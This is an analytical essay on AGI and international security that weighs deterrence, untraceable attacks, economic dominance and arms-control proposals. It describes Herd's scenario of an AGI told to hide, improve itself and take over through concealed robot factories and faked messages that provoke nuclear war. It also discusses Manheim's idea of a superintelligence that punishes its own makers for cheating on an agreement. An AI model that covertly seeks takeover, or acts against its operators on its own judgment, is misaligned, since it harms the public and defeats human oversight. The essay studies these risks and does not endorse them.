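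The first government with an AGI could try to stop anyone else from building one, by hacking rival projects and then monitoring the world for new ones. Herd thinks it probably won't, because the attempt might fail or start a nuclear war, and leaders may not have the nerve. More AGIs would then appear, until somebody told one to hide, improve itself and take over.

Herd imagines the AGI running robots that build more robots, underground if necessary or even far from Earth. These hidden factories would supply computing power and new weapons until one was good enough to use. An attacker might kill the people who controlled rival AGIs, bomb their data centres, or use faked messages to trick other states into firing nuclear weapons at one another. Herd thinks it is easier to set off an explosion by surprise than to stop one, so whoever abandons restraint first probably wins, and the losers would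 have no chance to retaliate.

A lot depends on how fast the hidden factories could grow. If they doubled every month, they would grow a thousandfold in ten months. If they doubled every year, that would take ten years, and spies would have far more chances to find them.

### Replies to Herd

One commenter on the post argued that if the first attack wins, the first state with an AGI should also find it easy to stop the others from getting one, and that if stopping them is hard, a later attacker should find it hard to win too. The reply was that an attack can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so a cautious government might put it off until somebody worse tried it.

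That reply is reasonable, but Herd's argument still depends on one state being ahead of its rivals. A state whose AGI is only as good as everyone else's has no obvious reason to expect victory. It would need to pull ahead without the others noticing, which is why the secret factories matter so much.

James Fearon, another commenter, doubts that attackers have such an advantage outside biology. In the collection by Mitre and colleagues, he expects AGI to favour the defender in conventional war, because an army taking territory has to expose itself to well-aimed fire. New weapons also take time to put into service. In *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig says that armed forces benefit from AI only as fast as they can absorb it. Herd's robots would avoid some of this delay because they would not have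 to persuade generals to adopt new weapons, but they would still need energy, raw materials and time to test what they built.

A more hopeful commenter noted that every government would have superhuman advice. If treating the situation as a fight to the finish would obviously lead to disaster, each AGI should warn its owner. Such warnings would help prevent blunders, but they would not restrain a leader willing to take the risk. And if attacking first really was advantageous, an honest AGI would have to say so.

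Herd never presented the scenario as inevitable. After the discussion, he concluded that a handful of superintelligent AIs controlled by a few governments might coexist, "but not indefinitely".

### What could still hit back

A simple model shows why the victim's ability to retaliate matters so much. Suppose a surprise attack disarms the victim with probability $\pi$ and wins the attacker a prize $V$. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker $D$. Attacking pays only if

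$$V > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,D.$$

If $D$ is 1,000 and the attack has an even chance of working, the prize must be worth more than 1,000 to justify it. That threshold falls to about 111 if the chance is 90 per cent, and to about 10 if it is 99 per cent. Tan contrasts this with the race to AGI, in which he expects the winner to dominate every field and leave nobody able to strike back. He assumes that only one state reaches AGI. If several have it, each can look for a means of striking back that would survive an attack.

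Nuclear weapons are the most obvious way for states with AGI to deter one another. Fearon argues that a state worried about its missiles would have many other ways to deliver a bomb. It could hide weapons on the seabed, smuggle them into the rival's territory, or release underwater drones near the rival's ports. He also relays a suggestion that missile submarines could patrol large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Some of these measures are dangerous. Hiding a nuclear weapon in a rival's city, for example, could start the war it was meant to prevent if the rival's government found it.

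The arsenal would also have to keep changing. Pruet and colleagues suppose, as an illustration, not a forecast, that from 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's life. If several states had AGI, the submarine's owner would have fast research too, so the danger would come from research on finding submarines advancing faster than research on hiding them.

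A state could also scatter copies of its AGI across many data centres. A model is easy to copy, but it needs chips to run on. If an attacker destroyed 95 per cent of the victim's chips, the surviving copies would have only the remaining 5 per cent, while the attacker's research continued at full speed. The surviving copies could help the victim recover, but to retaliate they would need missiles, drones or access to the attacker's networks. Giving the AGI such weapons, with orders to use them if the government fell, would raise the same problems as the Soviet Perimeter system.

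Pre-placed cyber capabilities are hidden footholds in a rival's networks, such as those that run its power grid. American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had gained this kind of access to US energy, water and transport systems. A state might not attack if it expected its own cities to lose power in retaliation. But a threat deters only if the rival knows about it, and proving that the access exists helps the rival find it. A state with hundreds of footholds could reveal one, but it could not be sure how many of the others would still work after a surprise attack, while the attacker can check its access just before it strikes. Footholds are therefore probably more useful for striking first than for retaliating.

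Suspicion of hidden access could still discourage war. Fearon notes that leaders who think a rival may have penetrated their systems cannot trust any complicated operation to go to plan, which makes starting a war riskier. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state might enter a confrontation without suspecting that its rival had already compromised its forces, so both sides would expect to win.

### Attacks that nobody can trace

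An engineered disease, a wave of power cuts or a killing by drone could have come from any of several attackers, unlike a missile strike. If an attacker would gain 20 from such an attack and lose 100 from retaliation, it must expect at least a one-in-five chance that the victim will identify it and respond in order to be deterred.

A smaller threat can deter an untraced attack better than a larger one if leaders are more likely to carry it out. Leaders would want to be almost certain who was responsible before they killed millions of people. Suppose nuclear retaliation would do the attacker 1,000 units of harm, but leaders would order it after only one untraced attack in a hundred. The expected harm is 10 units, too little to deter. If they would order a reprisal that did 100 units of harm one time in three, the expected harm would be about 33 units.

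If only two states have AGI, the victim of an attack has an obvious suspect, although it might blame its rival for an accident or a terrorist attack. If several states have AGI, one could attack a second while imitating a third, and let those two fight. The nuclear deception Herd imagines would work this way. None of the three kinds of second strike helps much, because a victim whose missiles, data centres and hackers are intact may still not know whom to retaliate against.

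Fearon thinks AGI will do more to spread destructive power than to upset the nuclear balance. If AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Retaliation is little use against someone who has no territory and may not mind dying. He hopes that the United States and China will cooperate against this danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. But governments will find the biology hard to monitor because the same work is used to make medicines.

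In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe the related problem that military and civilian AI often look identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by seeing a great many secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military AI recognisable. Companies would have a reason to join if membership gave them access to government contracts and valuable markets. Such standards might help a victim trace an attack to another member's armed forces, but they would help less against a terrorist using an ordinary civilian model.

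The volume discusses two dangers, an upset nuclear balance and the spread of destructive power, which can also combine. A government facing an unexplained epidemic would have to decide whether the cause was a laboratory accident, an attack by a small group, or the first step in an attack by a rival with AGI. If it also feared losing its nuclear missiles, it might feel it had to act before it knew.

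### Losing power without a fight

A state could also lose to a rival that never attacked it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how the leader in AI might come to dominate economically without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. AGI would let a country turn output into more workers, in the form of chips and robots, which would produce more output. Growth could then speed up as an economy got larger. In a simplified version without trade or copying, output follows

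$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is the starting output and $k$ sets the pace.

Suppose A starts with 60 per cent of world output and B with 40, and both economies keep growing, but A's grows faster. By the time A's output has doubled, B's has grown by half, and A's share is 67 per cent. When A's output is ten times its starting level, B's is two and a half times its own, and A's share is 86 per cent. When A's output has grown a hundredfold, B's has almost tripled, and A's share is 98 per cent.

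Trade among the other countries would make this harder, because the leader would then need more than half of world output to outgrow them. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share after developing AGI, and that the United States and its allies together already exceed it. Copying is a more serious obstacle, since followers can take apart the leader's robots or train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models. American companies would also want to sell AI services to foreign factories, so much of the new technology would end up abroad. Preventing that would take a large, coordinated effort, and Forethought is unsure whether any country would make it.

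In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) simulated a leader and a follower under a very wide range of assumptions. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the initial lead and how quickly capital could move. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for quantities that nobody knows, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma also stresses that economic dominance does not by itself let a state coerce others.

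A nuclear threat is hard to believe as a response to this kind of decline. Suppose B rates nuclear war as a loss of 100, and loses influence worth 2 each year as A grows. Even a 3 per cent risk of war, an expected loss of 3, would be worse than any single year's decline. After 25 years B would have lost 50, but a threat would not bring most of it back. It is also unclear what B would demand. A would have to stop growing or close factories, although it had done nothing that other states recognise as an attack. A could also retaliate, so B would be risking its own destruction to avoid losing influence.

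B's nuclear weapons would still protect it from invasion, as North Korea's do, so B might lose its influence but keep its independence. But a richer state can buy ways to defeat an arsenal. If A's income were a hundred times B's, A could spend the equivalent of B's entire output on missile defence and submarine hunting, using only 1 per cent of its own income. B's nuclear threats would become more believable as its survival came into question, but by then it might have fewer weapons that could reach A.

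With economic measures, by contrast, B has most reason to act early, when A's lead still looks tolerable. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower tried to slow the leader's research and hardware acquisition once the leader had five times the follower's income. Strong measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases where the lead had grown through investment and experience, but in only 12 per cent of those where AI was speeding up its own improvement.

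Political domination would be gradual as well. A government whose factories and offices ran on a rival's AGI would hesitate to defy that rival for fear of losing the service. AGI could also improve propaganda, though Fearon doubts that it could make most of a population believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead. Few people would believe a state that threatened nuclear war over a service contract or propaganda. A state would protect itself better by running its own AGI, provided the model was good enough to replace the foreign one.

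States could try to reassure one another that none would use AGI to dominate the others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that safeguards built into AI hardware could support a guarantee that AI development would not significantly change the balance among major powers. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern a model's behavior. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AGI could help states make binding commitments, which would address the risk that a rising state later breaks its promises. Each idea depends on rivals being able to check that the safeguard works and that its owner cannot remove it.

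### Clearer thinking or faster mistakes

In the collection by Mitre and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. States go to war partly because they misread each other, and AGI could help by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement. Governments and companies could run separate simulators but agree on how to test them and present the results. Even partial agreement about the consequences of a move might make diplomacy easier. She therefore thinks fast, fairly open development could be safer than slow, secret development.

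Her argument works only if rivals can see enough of each other's progress to form similar expectations, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI power is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can disagree about who is ahead. A simulator would not resolve that disagreement if each side gave it a different estimate.

In the same volume, Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger. He describes a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another so fast that the fighting escalates before any leader understands it. Leaders in past crises usually had some time to talk. The Cold War powers also had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

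Kreps and Brundage also disagree about when AGI will arrive. Kreps assumed in 2025 that it was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then makes her timetable look much too slow. A rapid arrival would shorten the murky period, as she wants, but it would come without the shared tests and openness that were supposed to make it safe.

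Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely even if AGI improves its chance of success. He is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Karl Mueller emphasises in his chapter that such fears can be dangerous even if they are mistaken.

### Two states or ten

Each additional AGI state could come into conflict with any of the existing ones, so $n$ states form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that could go to war. If each pair has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of war each year, the risk of at least one war rises quickly as $n$ grows.

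| States | Pairs | Risk of war over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 3 | 3% |
| 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 45 | 36% |

In reality, the risk of war varies between pairs of states. India and Pakistan are far more likely to fight than Britain and France. If only five of the 45 pairs were serious rivals and the rest had no chance of war, the ten-year risk would be about 5 per cent instead of 36 per cent.

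The risks are not independent either. Alliances can pull other states into a war that begins between two. If several governments relied on the same faulty warning software, their false alarms might come on the same day. This clustering makes the chance of at least one war lower than in the table, but a war that did happen could involve most of the ten states.

The nuclear record provides little evidence about the right figure. Nine states have had nuclear weapons since North Korea's first test in 2006, which makes 36 pairs over twenty years. If each pair had a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war, the chance of seeing no nuclear war in that time would still have been about 49 per cent. If the yearly chance were 1 per cent, that outcome would have been very unlikely.

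Herd is only partly reassured by that record because it involves "only nine participants". A later commenter objected that more participants might strengthen deterrence, since "everyone else" forms a natural alliance against an aggressor. For example, if the chances were independent, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of disarming each rival would have only a 39 per cent chance of disarming nine. But the others have to be willing to retaliate for an attack on someone else and know who did it.

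More states also means more leaders, and so a greater chance that one of them is reckless. Suppose each state has a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of being ruled by someone who would launch an AGI attack whatever the odds of success. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such ruler is about 10 per cent with two states and 39 per cent with ten. The prospect of fighting all the other states would not deter such a ruler, though it may restrain leaders who weigh the odds. The danger from reckless leaders is closer to what Herd fears.

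Cooperation would also be easier among a small number of states. Herd hopes that a few AGI states with similar values might act together to stop anyone else from building AGI, perhaps by monitoring the whole world through an encrypted system that protects privacy. He is not sure such a system is possible. States outside the group might see the arrangement as permanent domination by its members.

### Manheim's agreement to punish defectors

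*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that states and companies publicly agree on how to punish anyone who breaks a future agreement on superintelligence. The punishment should outweigh whatever the defector gained. The proposal sets no limits on AI, but it would reinforce the limits that others negotiate.

If the punishment is $m$ times the gain and the defector expects to suffer it with probability $q$, defecting does not pay when

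$$qm > 1.$$

A punishment twice as large as the gain from defecting deters a state only if the punishment is more than 50 per cent likely. For a punishment ten times as large as the gain, that threshold falls to 10 per cent, although no punishment can take more than the defector has.

Manheim makes the unusual suggestion that the future superintelligence would enforce the agreement. If people discussed the agreement widely enough, it would be in the AI's training data and hard to hide. A friendly superintelligence that learned its makers had cheated could refuse to reward them, or punish them. Anyone tempted to cheat would have to worry about this in advance.

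The proposal fits poorly with AGI that simply follows orders. Manheim accepts that an AI loyal only to its operators might ignore their promises to others, but argues that building one would be self-defeating because it could not be trusted. However, a government would probably trust an obedient AI more than one that might punish it. It could also test its AI for any inclination to enforce outside agreements and train that inclination away, and the governments most likely to cheat would have the most reason to do this.

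Other states could carry out the punishment themselves, and a public agreement made beforehand might help them act together. They would have to discover the cheating early, though, because a defector that built superintelligence could soon be too strong to punish. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally".
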